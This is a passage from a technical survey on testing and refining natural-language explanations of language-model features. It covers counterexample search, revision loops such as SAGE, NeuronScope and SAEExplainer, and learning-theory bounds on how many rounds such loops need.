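Token injection inserts the tokens on which the feature is most active into unrelated text. Unlike paraphrase, it keeps the suspicious words and discards the meaning. If the explanation is about meaning and the feature still fires, the result is a miss. The method needs no language model, but it only tests tokens already associated with the feature, and the resulting text is often ungrammatical. A miss on such text counts as a counterexample only if the domain *D* admits it.

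A broader version puts every token in the vocabulary into a few short templates, such as "The word is ___". With 100,000 tokens and five templates of ten tokens each, this takes 5 million tokens, half as many as Delphi's standard sample, and the same runs can be used for every feature. The search is exhaustive for claims about single words within those templates. It might well have exposed the error in the "days of the week" explanation of a neuron, through both "Philadelphia" (a miss) and "Thursday" (a false alarm). But it can't detect anything that depends on a combination of words, so the "stop" feature would not activate on any token and would look dead. Trying all pairs of tokens would take 10 billion runs per template.

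### The search for reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang, Chen and Sojoudi, 2026) combines injection, paraphrase and model-written text to test other researchers' claim that some features in several models track reasoning. The usual evidence for this claim is that these features are more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary text.

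The paper gives a theoretical reason to doubt this evidence. Reasoning text often contains a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", which may occupy a single direction in the hidden state. The content varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. In a simplified model of a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity penalty λ reduces the size of every entry by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero. If the cue has norm 1 and the content has the same norm spread over 100 directions, the content typically has size 0.1 in each direction. With λ = 0.6, the cue survives at 0.7 and almost all the content disappears. A feature could then separate reasoning from other text by detecting the cue alone.

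The experiments used two collections of reasoning text, one of mathematics and one of general questions, and a sample of the Pile as ordinary text, all cut to 64 tokens. For each combination of model, layer and collection, the team took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, as measured by Cohen's *d* (the gap between two means divided by their standard deviation).

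In the injection test, the team inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, typically three, into ordinary passages. It tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting them at the front or scattering them, and kept whichever raised the activation most. Putting them at the front was usually enough. The team reported that 45% to 90% of the candidates activated across 22 configurations, but that range fits only the 14 main ones. With the additional models and rankings included, the range is 43% to 96%.

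However, the features counted as "activated" include those whose mean activation rose by only *d* = 0.2, conventionally a small effect. Under the paper's stricter threshold of *d* ≥ 0.8, the share ranges from 23% to 66% across the main configurations. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. A few tokens clearly strongly affect many of these features, but they don't always account for the whole response.

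The team then passed features that had resisted injection to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with up to 20 features per configuration. The search ran as follows:

1. Gemini saw the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning passages, with the activation on each token, and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects.
2. It wrote five non-reasoning texts that fitted the hypothesis, and five paraphrases of activating reasoning passages that kept the meaning but changed the wording.
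3. The team ran all ten through the model. A non-reasoning text counted if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below a tenth of that threshold, or 5% of the maximum.
4. The cycle repeated up to ten times, and stopped early once three texts of each type had counted.

The paper treats the feature as a detector of reasoning, so it calls the non-reasoning texts that activate the feature "false positives" and the paraphrases that do not activate it "false negatives". Here, we are testing the explanation "this feature fires on reasoning", so the paper's false positives are misses and its false negatives are false alarms.

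Gemini classified all 248 features as responding to something other than reasoning, 236 of them with high confidence. It did the same for another 117 features in three additional models. One feature responded to "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It activated as strongly on a text about wiping a table as on a plan for solving a problem, and did not activate on a paraphrase that contained the same sum about marbles but not the phrase.

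Search of this kind is slow. On one GPU, finding the candidates and running the injection test took about an hour for 100 features. The model-guided search took about two hours for 20 or fewer, which is at least six minutes per feature. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 in calls to Llama 3.1. At six minutes per feature, the model-guided search would take 17 years on one GPU to cover that many.

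### What three counterexamples prove

A single real counterexample refutes an "all and only" claim, and these counterexamples are strong as measurements because the thresholds exclude most borderline activations. A text that reaches half the feature's maximum clearly activates it, and one that stays under 5% barely activates it.

Their labels are less reliable. Gemini wrote the "non-reasoning" texts, and some of them look like reasoning. One begins "To answer this question about the perfect sourdough, I need to identify" and goes on to plan an explanation of fermentation. The opposite error also seems possible, since one supposed paraphrase of a planning passage only states that ethical risks in AI development are greatest during data collection. If the paraphrase lost the reasoning, the feature was correctly inactive. The wiped table is a much better counterexample, and there are many like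 it, but a sound verifier would need someone other than the writer to check the labels.

Three counterexamples also don't give an error rate. Gemini wrote these texts to break the claim, so the share that succeeded depends on Gemini's skill as much as on the feature's quality. A feature could fail on three invented texts about housework and still be accurate for nearly all the reasoning a model produces in practice.

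The bigger gap is the lack of a positive control. None of the paper's experiments runs the search on a feature already known to be good, so we can't tell how often such a feature would fail too. Suppose a feature responds correctly to 90% of the texts written to break it. Ten rounds provide 50 attempts at each type of counterexample. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least three counterexamples is 0.89 for each type and 0.79 for both, so a feature that most researchers would be pleased with would usually meet the stopping rule. The search rarely needed ten rounds, though. It finished within two for three quarters of the 153 features in the paper's statistics, which suggests error rates much higher than 10%. Running the same search on a few features with well-established meanings would show how much higher.

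Another, simpler reason to expect a result of 0 out of 248 is that the features were never close to firing on all reasoning and nothing else. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, even for the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text, a random reasoning passage activated the feature more strongly than a random ordinary passage only 67% of the time on average. Testing on ordinary text would have been enough to show this. The search also shows what the features respond to instead. The paper limits its conclusion to single features with a single meaning, and leaves open that reasoning may be spread across many features at once.

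Texts that refute the original explanation can support Gemini's new hypotheses. For example, a passage about wiping a table that begins "First, I need to" refutes "reasoning" but confirms "the phrase *First, I need to*". Testing the new explanation would require a new search for counterexamples, such as texts that contain the phrase but don't activate the feature.

### How well language models find counterexamples

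The most direct measurement comes from programming. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from 324 incorrect programs submitted to programming contests. The model is given the problem and the incorrect program, and has to write code that prints a valid input on which the program gives the wrong answer. Running the incorrect program and a correct one on that input shows whether the model succeeded.

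| Model | Problems solved (estimate) | Programs refuted, one prompt | Refuted when also shown a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

The first column is estimated from each model's contest rating, so the comparison is rough. The two strongest models could probably solve nearly half of these problems but could refute fewer than a tenth of the wrong solutions. Letting the models run code raised DeepSeek-R1's refutation rate to 8.6% but did not help o3-mini.

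These rates should not carry over directly to feature explanations, because REFUTE is deliberately hard. It excludes 58 of 403 programs that random inputs broke within a minute, and the typical remaining program had passed 17 tests before failing one. First-draft explanations are much cruder. For example, 19 of 50 Delphi explanations failed. An explanation that has been corrected several times is probably closer to REFUTE's programs in difficulty, since the easy counterexamples are gone.

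The other reason is that a counterexample finder for feature explanations can check its work. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to search with random inputs, the models had to write their own slow but correct program for comparison. On average, 35% of the samples ended in an invalid counterexample, and a faulty comparison program caused 86% of those. When the search could use a known correct solution instead, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 4.0% to 9.9%. A feature's measured activation can serve as that correct solution, at least for whether the feature fires.

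REFUTE also gives some support for combining methods. With random search, o3-mini did slightly worse overall than with a plain prompt, but it found counterexamples for a further 6% of the programs on which its other strategies had failed. The models' success was not clearly related to the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the program's author or the number of tests the program had passed. It would therefore be hard to predict which wrong explanations a finder will fail to refute.

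All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far stronger, so 9% is out of date as an estimate of what a finder can do. More recently, Gemini 3 Pro did much better against the supposed reasoning features. It needed only one round for 31% of the 153 features, meaning that at least three of its first five attempts at each type of counterexample succeeded. But "reasoning" was a broad claim that fitted these features poorly, and a narrow explanation such as "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" would leave the same model far fewer counterexamples to find.

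## Revising the explanation

A counterexample shows that an explanation is wrong about one text. The proposer then has to find an explanation that does better on all texts, and it has five possible repairs:

| Repair | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The feature stays silent on texts that the explanation covers | "the word *stop*" becomes "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
| Widen | The feature fires on texts just outside the explanation | "*stop* after *don't*" becomes "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
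| Split | The misses resemble one another but not the covered texts | "river banks" becomes "river banks" and "insurance" |
| Discard | The feature stays silent on nearly everything the explanation covers | "web development" goes, and the proposer starts again from the activating passages |
| Reject the counterexample | The reader misjudged whether the explanation covers the text | the explanation stays as it is |

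Narrowing an explanation removes texts from its coverage, so it can fix false alarms but not misses, and it may create new misses. Widening adds texts, so it can fix misses but may create false alarms. The type of counterexample therefore determines whether to narrow or widen the explanation, but not by how much. For example, if "The bus stop is closed" is a false alarm for "the word *stop*", the explanation could be narrowed to "the word *stop*, except after *bus*". This fixes that one sentence, but the new explanation still fails on "a stop sign".

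A revision can even move the explanation in the wrong direction. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, DAFI, with a list that matches each kind of failure to a repair. If the feature doesn't fire on texts written to fit the explanation, DAFI narrows the explanation to the token pattern it has observed. If the feature fires on nearby texts written to fall outside the explanation, DAFI adds explicit exclusions. But those texts are misses, which an exclusion can't fix. The exclusion may still raise DAFI's score, because a language model writes the next nearby texts from the revised explanation and will probably include the things it excludes.

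It can be hard to tell when to discard an explanation, because the feature may respond to only a tiny part of what the explanation covers. In one case from *SAEExplainer*, GPT-5 explained a feature as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced no activation. A list of film titles containing "Hates" activated the feature strongly. "Hates" is such a verb, so a proposer could arrive at it by narrowing the explanation, but it might have to rule out many other verbs first. Going back to the activating passages would be quicker.

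Rejecting a counterexample is the riskiest repair, because a proposer who can dismiss contrary evidence can defend any explanation. The activation is measured, so once the threshold is fixed, only the reader's judgement can be disputed. A sensible rule is to have a second reader judge the text without seeing the activation, and to drop the counterexample only if the second reader disagrees with the first.

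### SAGE

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe a loop that uses versions of all five repairs. SAGE divides the work among four roles, and GPT-5 plays all of them. The Explainer reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes several rival explanations. The Designer writes a text to test each one, and the Analyzer examines the feature's activation on that text. The Reviewer chooses what to do with the explanation. (The paper's overview assigns the choice to the Reviewer and its detailed description assigns it to the Analyzer, which matters little when one model plays both.) There are four options:

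- *Accept* the explanation if the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted.
- *Reject* it if repeated tests fail.
- *Refine* it if the activation partly matches the prediction. SAGE then rewrites both the explanation and the test.
- *Refute* it if the activation contradicts the prediction. Despite the name, SAGE keeps the explanation and writes a different test to find out what went wrong.

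"Refute" is therefore a cautious way of rejecting the counterexample. SAGE splits an explanation by accepting several rivals for the same feature. The loop runs until SAGE has accepted or rejected every explanation or reached a maximum number of turns. The Reviewer then checks the evidence and can order further tests up to three times before combining the accepted explanations into a final description.

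The experiments covered three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The team sampled ten features from each of four layers per model, 120 in all, and started with four explanations for each feature. In a separate test, starting with 5, 10 or 15 explanations gave predictive accuracies of 0.648, 0.664 and 0.667, so the exact number seems to matter little.

The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-shot method, also using GPT-5. The paper compares the two on two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the explanation, and the score is the share that activate the feature at more than half of its maximum on the ten starting passages. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and true activations, as in OpenAI's score of 2023, on held-out passages. These are the averages over the four layers:

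| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose by 0.07 on average. Generative accuracy probably improved more partly because it repeats SAGE's own test, in which a model writes a text that fits the explanation and checks whether the feature fires. The test can reveal when an explanation wrongly predicts that the feature will fire, but it can't reveal triggers the explanation omits, so an explanation that names one reliable trigger and leaves out five others will pass every time.

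SAGE's prompts ask for some negative controls, which are texts that shouldn't activate the feature, and a control that does activate it counts as a miss. But most of the tests are texts that should activate the feature. This fits Liu and colleagues' later finding that SAGE's explanations were correct for 84.6% of the texts that should activate the feature and 72.8% of nearby texts that shouldn't.

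### One feature through three rounds

One of SAGE's published cases is a feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia described as firing on English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found zero activation on both, and ended with a much narrower explanation, the suffix of "can't".

The steps between the two explanations below are invented, as are all the counts and sentences. The example uses 200 passages, of which 40 contain "can't", 100 contain some other contraction with "n't", and 60 contain neither. In 30 of the 40, "can't" comes directly before a verb. Two of the 60 contain "cant", without the apostrophe. The feature fires on all 40 passages with "can't" and on the two with "cant". The proposer receives only the counterexamples that the finder reports, not these totals.

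Round 1 tests "contractions with *n't*":

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 40 | 100 |
| Not covered | 2 | 58 |

Recall is 0.95, but precision is only 0.29. The finder reports two false alarms, "She won't come" and "I don't know". The proposer rechecks the activating passages, which include "I can't swim" and "They can't find it", and narrows the explanation.

Round 2 tests "*can't* directly before a verb":

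| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 30 | 0 |
| Not covered | 12 | 158 |

Precision is now perfect, but recall has fallen to 0.71. A loop that tests only texts that fit the explanation would stop here because they all activate the feature, and the explanation would probably score perfectly on generative accuracy. To find the mistake, the finder has to test a text that doesn't fit the explanation, such as "Sorry, I can't," which activates the feature and is therefore a miss.

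The proposer now widens the explanation to "contractions that express inability or refusal". This covers "Sorry, I can't", but it also covers "She won't come", which was a false alarm in round 1. Checking the draft against the earlier counterexamples rules it out before any new search, so the proposer writes another.

Round 3 tests "the suffix of *can't*":

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
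|---|---|---|
| Covered | 40 | 0 |
| Not covered | 2 | 158 |

Precision is 1 and recall is back to 0.95. The two remaining misses are the passages with "cant". If the reader treats "cant" as a misspelling of "can't", the explanation covers both passages and has no errors left. Otherwise, the proposer should add "with or without the apostrophe".

### Re-running stored counterexamples

In classical CEGIS, every new candidate must agree with all the counterexamples so far. If the loop has collected texts *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>t</sub>, the next explanation has to satisfy

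$$\mathrm{covers}(E_{t+1}, x_i) = \mathrm{fires}(x_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, t$$

This rule shrank the set of possible intervals from 110 to 2 in the search for 7–12, and it prevents a refuted candidate from coming back.

A solver enforces the rule automatically. A language model may have the old counterexamples in its prompt, but nothing forces its new explanation to fit them. SAGE logs every explanation, test text and activation, and uses the log to inform later explanations and tests, but Han and colleagues describe no step that checks a new explanation against it.

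Such a step is easy to add:

1. Store every counterexample with its measured activation, along with the original activating passages.
2. When the proposer writes a draft, have the reader judge whether it covers each stored text, without showing the reader the activation.
3. If a judgement disagrees with the stored activation, give that text back to the proposer and ask for another draft.
4. Start a new search only when a draft agrees with every stored text.

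The model under study doesn't have to run again, so the only extra computation is the calls to the proposer and the reader. Checking five drafts against 20 stored texts takes 100 judgements, and one call can cover many of them. Checking the drafts before the search would make sense, because the search usually takes more computation.

The reader makes mistakes. If it misjudges 5% of texts, independently of one another, a correct explanation has only a 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36 probability of passing all 20 checks. A rule that requires passing every check would therefore reject many good explanations, and the proposer might write worse ones to fit the reader's mistakes. Taking the majority of three independent readings for each text raises the probability to about 0.86, although three readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent.

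The stored texts can also help find these faulty judgements. If several quite different drafts fit every stored text except one, the reader may well have misjudged that text, and a fresh reader should check it before the proposer changes anything else. The mismatch could also be the first sign of a second meaning, in which case searching for similar texts should turn up more misses.

Passing the check doesn't make an explanation good, so the limit on the number of alternatives still has to apply.

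### Splitting and branching

SAGE splits an explanation only if several of its starting explanations survive. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, split first and revise afterwards. Their system explains individual neurons, which are more often polysemantic than the features of sparse autoencoders. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating passages and writes a long raw explanation that keeps every plausible cue.
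2. GPT-4o breaks this into separate conditions, each a full sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or "This neuron fires when".
3. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar numbers. The sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes the starting explanation for that meaning.
4. GPT-4o revises each starting explanation for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

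The score is again the correlation between predicted and true activations, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator. The team tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The revision stage raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.55, with gains between 0.05 and 0.10 in every layer. Some of this may come from selection alone, because the system uses the same kind of score to pick the best of up to 40 candidates. NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Typical neurons may have fewer, because the team tested the ones that fired most often in each layer.

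NeuronScope revises explanations without using counterexamples. Its revision stage gives GPT-4o the earlier explanations and their scores, but not the texts that caused the errors. A low score doesn't show whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow, as a single false alarm or miss would, so GPT-4o has to guess which way to revise it.

The number of meanings is also fixed before revision begins, so revision can't restore a meaning that was lost earlier. This may have happened in the paper's worked example, a neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The first raw explanation is that the neuron responds strongly to calculation, in words like "Calculate" and "Compute", and two of the 16 separate conditions repeat this. None of the six final explanations includes it, while three of them are about comment marks or the start of a comment in code. If the neuron does respond to "Compute", the splitting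 stage lost a real meaning, which a search for misses could recover.

Ma and colleagues revise explanations in a tree, which can keep several versions of an explanation alive at once. This suits counterexamples well, because one counterexample usually allows several repairs. After the miss "Sorry, I can't", for example, a tree could branch into three explanations:

- "contractions that express inability or refusal";
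- "*can't* directly before a verb or at the end of a sentence";
- "the suffix of *can't*".

The stored sentence "She won't come" eliminates the explanation about inability or refusal. The other two agree on every stored text, so the finder needs a text on which they differ, such as "You can't always win", where an adverb follows "can't". This is more efficient than testing each explanation separately, because one activation is certain to refute one of the two. However, with three branches per round, a tree grows to 27 explanations after three rounds unless the loop drops the weaker ones.

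### Training the proposer

All these systems revise one feature's explanation at a time, without making the proposer better at the next feature. *SAEExplainer*, from June 2026, uses the activations to train the proposer itself. The researchers insert the feature's decoder vector directly into the proposer's hidden state, rather than giving it activating passages to read, and train the proposer to describe the vector in words. The proposer is the instruction-tuned version of the model under study, so the vector has the right length.

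In training, the proposer first learns the basic task from existing Neuronpedia explanations. It then writes six candidate explanations for each of several thousand further features. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of the four produces.

The best candidate becomes the preferred explanation. The rejected one is the highest-scoring candidate that scores at least 15% below the best, or the lowest-scoring candidate if none does. Under this rule, a rejected explanation can activate the feature quite strongly if another candidate does clearly better, although the paper describes rejected explanations as plausible but non-activating.

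The proposer learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred explanation and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one. The proposer in training assigns an explanation the probability π<sub>θ</sub>, and a copy frozen at the start of the round assigns it π<sub>ref</sub>. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the proposer may move from the copy. The loss falls when the proposer makes the preferred explanation more likely relative to the rejected one. After one round, the improved proposer writes new candidates for a second.

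For example, before DPO, the proposer's explanation for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature strongly enough to count. After one round of DPO, the explanation was about shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts counted. After two rounds, it had narrowed to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all of the texts counted.

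The researchers tested the method on 300 new features in each of six layers, two per model. SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six, between 27% and 58%, and beat the strongest alternative, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations on Neuronpedia, by 3 to 9 percentage points. It didn't score highest on every measure. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for example, explanations from Claude and GPT-5 each passed the input test for 86% of features, compared with 84% for SAEExplainer.

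A small human test is more informative about breadth. For each of 50 features, three people read an explanation and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. On average, they chose correctly for 43.7 features with SAEExplainer's explanations, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would give 25.

Like SAGE's tests, the training score never penalises a miss. It also leaves many false alarms unpenalised, because only the best of the four texts counts. In the constructed figures for "contractions with *n't*", 40 of the 140 covered passages contain "can't". If texts written from that explanation use "can't" at the same rate, at least one of four will contain it 74% of the time. The broad explanation would then score about as well as the correct one.

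The paper also finds signs that explanations became too narrow. As the number of candidates per feature rose from 2 to 10, generative accuracy increased, but the explanations got worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. The researchers attribute this to a preference for explanations that produce high activations but cover less of the feature's meaning. Scoring each candidate on all four texts, and also on activating passages it should cover, would penalise both kinds of error.

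DAFI learns from earlier repairs without training. It saves successful revisions as written notes and condenses recurring patterns into general advice for later features. Liu and colleagues report that after DAFI had built up notes on 120 features, the share of 50 held-out features that met all of its criteria rose from 58% to 92%. The criteria also cover a feature's effect on the model's output, so it's unclear how much the notes improved the explanations of what makes a feature fire.

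## How many rounds the loop needs

Under ideal conditions, checking every draft against the stored counterexamples guarantees that the loop ends. The hypothesis class must be finite and contain a correct explanation, the proposer must be consistent (each new explanation agrees with every counterexample so far), and the verifier must be sound and complete.

With *N* candidate explanations, the loop needs at most *N* − 1 counterexamples to leave only the correct one, or 1,023 for 1,024 candidates. Because the verifier is complete, it answers any wrong explanation with a text on which the explanation and the feature disagree. A consistent proposer can't give that explanation again, so each counterexample eliminates at least one candidate. The correct explanation is never eliminated, because the verifier is sound and its counterexamples therefore agree with that explanation.

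Some classes are this slow. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) discusses a class in which each candidate covers exactly one item. Suppose a feature fires on one word out of 1,024, and every explanation has the form "fires only on the word *w*". If the feature fires on "river" and the proposer guesses "lamp", the counterexample can be either "lamp", a false alarm that eliminates one candidate, or "river", a miss that identifies the correct word. A finder that always returns the false alarm can force 1,023 rounds, but if the finder picks one of the two at random, the loop takes about two rounds on average.

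SAGE and other loops that mostly look for false alarms are therefore at a disadvantage here. Braverman and colleagues prove a more general result about symmetric finders, which consider only where the explanation and the feature disagree and would choose the same text if the two were swapped. Picking a disagreement at random and picking the shortest one are both symmetric. With such a finder, the expected number of rounds is at most proportional to the class's Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of yes-or-no questions, each chosen after the previous answer, for which every pattern of answers fits some candidate. The one-word class has a dimension of 1, because a "yes" to any word leaves a single candidate.

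### Halving the candidates

The halving algorithm needs few rounds even against the least helpful finder. For each text, it predicts whatever the majority of the remaining candidates predict, rather than proposing a single candidate. If the prediction is wrong on some text, at least half of the candidates were wrong there, and the algorithm discards them. From 1,024 candidates, at most 512 remain after one counterexample, 256 after two, and one after ten.

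The learner that searched for the interval 7–12 was in effect using this method. Because all its remaining intervals contained the number 10, their majority vote was always an interval too. Starting from 110 intervals, the learner was therefore guaranteed to find the answer within six counterexamples, and it needed four.

When explanations are written in words, their majority vote usually isn't itself an explanation. "Any text that fits more than half of these 1,024 descriptions" makes definite predictions, but a reader learns nothing about the feature from it. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking, where a majority vote can put A above B, B above C and C above A, which isn't a ranking.

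Ordinary explanations can be refined at a similar speed in two ways. One is to use random counterexamples. According to *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018), an earlier algorithm by Angluin and Dohrn then needs an expected log<sub>2</sub> *N* rounds for *N* candidates, or 10 for 1,024. The other is to test texts that separate the candidates, which is also how to choose between branches in a tree of explanations. Jha and Seshia describe a synthesis method that uses inputs on which two remaining programs differ, and runs the demanding correctness check only when one program is left. If eight drafts remain and a text divides them four against four, one measurement eliminates half of them whatever the result. The one-word class has no such texts, because each word separates a single candidate from all the others.

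### Teaching dimension

A perfectly helpful finder, one that already knew the right explanation, would still have to supply a minimum amount of evidence. The teaching dimension measures this minimum. For each candidate *c* in a class *C*, take the smallest set of labelled examples that fits *c* and no other candidate. The teaching dimension is the size of that set for the hardest candidate:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \text{ singles out } c} |T|$$

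Take a class of three explanations and three texts:

| Explanation | "The bus stop is closed." | "I don't stop here." | "The rain won't stop." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" | covered | covered | covered |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | not covered | covered | not covered |
| "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | not covered | covered | covered |

If the feature fires on the bus sentence, only the top explanation fits, and if it doesn't fire on the rain sentence, only the middle one fits. Identifying the bottom one requires both sentences, so the teaching dimension is 2. For the intervals between 1 and 20 it is 4, because identifying 7–12 requires knowing that 7 and 12 are inside and that 6 and 13 are outside.

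Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples a synthesis loop needs to identify its hardest target. The bound applies to ruling out every other candidate. A proposer can guess the target by luck from fewer examples, and a complete verifier will confirm the guess, as in the interval search.

The teaching dimension can be as high as *N* − 1. If a feature may fire on exactly one of 1,023 words or on none, showing that it fires on none requires testing all 1,023, because it could still fire on any untested word. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a synthesis problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and we shouldn't expect a loop's finder to choose the ideal set of texts.

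### Infinite classes and limited memory

The counting argument fails when the class is infinite, because removing candidates one at a time may never exhaust it. For example, a proposer can start with "the word *stop*, except after *bus*" and keep adding exceptions, such as "or *pit*". Every draft fits all the evidence so far, and every counterexample is real. But if there is always another exception, the loop never reaches "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*".

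*Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that, even with random counterexamples, no limit on the expected number of rounds holds for every target in an infinite version of the one-word class. The feature's word may be so rare that the finder almost always returns the false alarm. But if the targets are also drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the average number of rounds is bounded, roughly in proportion to the Littlestone dimension. A loop could therefore be quick for most features even though no fixed number of rounds is enough for all of them.

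For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia ask whether a learner eventually settles on the right program, even if it can't tell that it has. In their model, the learner receives a stream of positive examples, and every counterexample is a false alarm. They compare kinds of counterexample by which classes of programs a learner can master with them:

| Counterexamples | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with fixed memory |
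|---|---|---|
| The smallest one | same classes as with arbitrary ones | same classes |
| Only those below a fixed size | fewer classes | fewer classes |
| Only those smaller than some earlier positive example | fewer classes | gains some classes, loses others |

Asking for the smallest counterexample doesn't expand what the learner can learn, because the learner can find it anyway by testing smaller inputs one at a time. Asking for it may still help in practice, since a short sentence is easier to interpret than a long one. A fixed size limit is harmful because a finder that writes only 32-token passages can never refute an explanation that fails only on longer ones.

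The bottom-right entry is the surprising one. A learner with fixed memory keeps its current candidate, the newest evidence and a fixed amount of other information, so it forgets most earlier examples. If counterexamples must be smaller than some past positive example, the learner can use the verifier's replies to work out how large the forgotten examples were, and therefore how far to search to recover them.

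A language model's context window, the limited text it can read at once, resembles this fixed memory. This is only an analogy, because the theorems describe evidence that grows without limit, while a few dozen short counterexamples fit easily into a prompt. The analogy is closest when the prompt contains only the latest explanation and the latest counterexample. Checking drafts against a stored list of counterexamples largely removes the problem of limited memory.

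### Where explanations in words break the proof

All the conditions of the termination proof can fail in a loop that works with language. An incomplete verifier may stop the loop too early, while four other failures can keep it running:

- **The class is open-ended.** A length limit makes it finite but doesn't help much. There are 10<sup>80</sup> ways to string together 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Halving would need at most 265 counterexamples, but only by taking votes among 10<sup>80</sup> candidates.
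- **The proposer may contradict earlier evidence.** A language model can return to an explanation that a previous counterexample ruled out.
- **No short explanation may be exactly right.** Every draft then has real counterexamples, and a good finder will keep finding them.
- **Borderline texts get inconsistent labels.** If the reader covers a text in one round and not in the next, the evidence may rule out the correct explanation.

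False counterexamples can add many rounds even when the learner allows for them. In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026), a learner has to find the correct ranking of *n* items, and up to *k* of the counterexamples it receives may be false. In the worst case, any learner that proposes only rankings needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* + *nk* rounds, so each additional false counterexample can add a number of rounds proportional to *n*.

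A forgetful proposer can get stuck even with a perfect verifier. In this invented case, the proposer sees only its latest explanation and the latest counterexample:

| Round | Explanation | Counterexample | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "*stop* after *don't*" | "The rain won't stop." (miss) | widen |
| 2 | "*stop* after a negative word" | "They never stop here." (false alarm) | narrow |
| 3 | "*stop* after *don't*" | "The rain won't stop." (miss) | widen |

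Each repair correctly fixes the latest error, yet the loop repeats every two rounds. Checking drafts against stored counterexamples would break the cycle by rejecting the round 3 explanation, which fails on the rain sentence. The check wouldn't help if the reader's judgment of a stored text kept changing. If no short explanation is exactly right, the check ends the cycle, but the proposer eventually can't write any draft that passes.

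Such cycles occur in practice when language models repair code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, gave two small models 40 submissions to each of 20 programming problems and repeatedly asked them to fix any bugs. The models saw only the current program, without its history or test results. They often ended up adding and removing the same changes, and some loops alternated forever between a correct program and an incorrect one. Cycles were more common when the model changed one passage at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. Patching a single clause of a feature explanation might carry a similar risk, though nobody seems to have tested this.

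### The 4/δ bound

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a much more optimistic estimate for loops that pair a language model with a formal verifier. They model the loop as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. A program passes through four stages:

1. The language model generates the code.
2. The code compiles.
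3. The system finds loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats.
4. A solver proves that the program is correct.

After these comes a final state, "Verified", which the process never leaves. In each attempt, the program moves to the next stage with probability δ. Otherwise it stays where it is and tries again. If *m* is the expected number of attempts at one stage, then

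$$m = 1 + (1-\delta)\,m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{1}{\delta}$$

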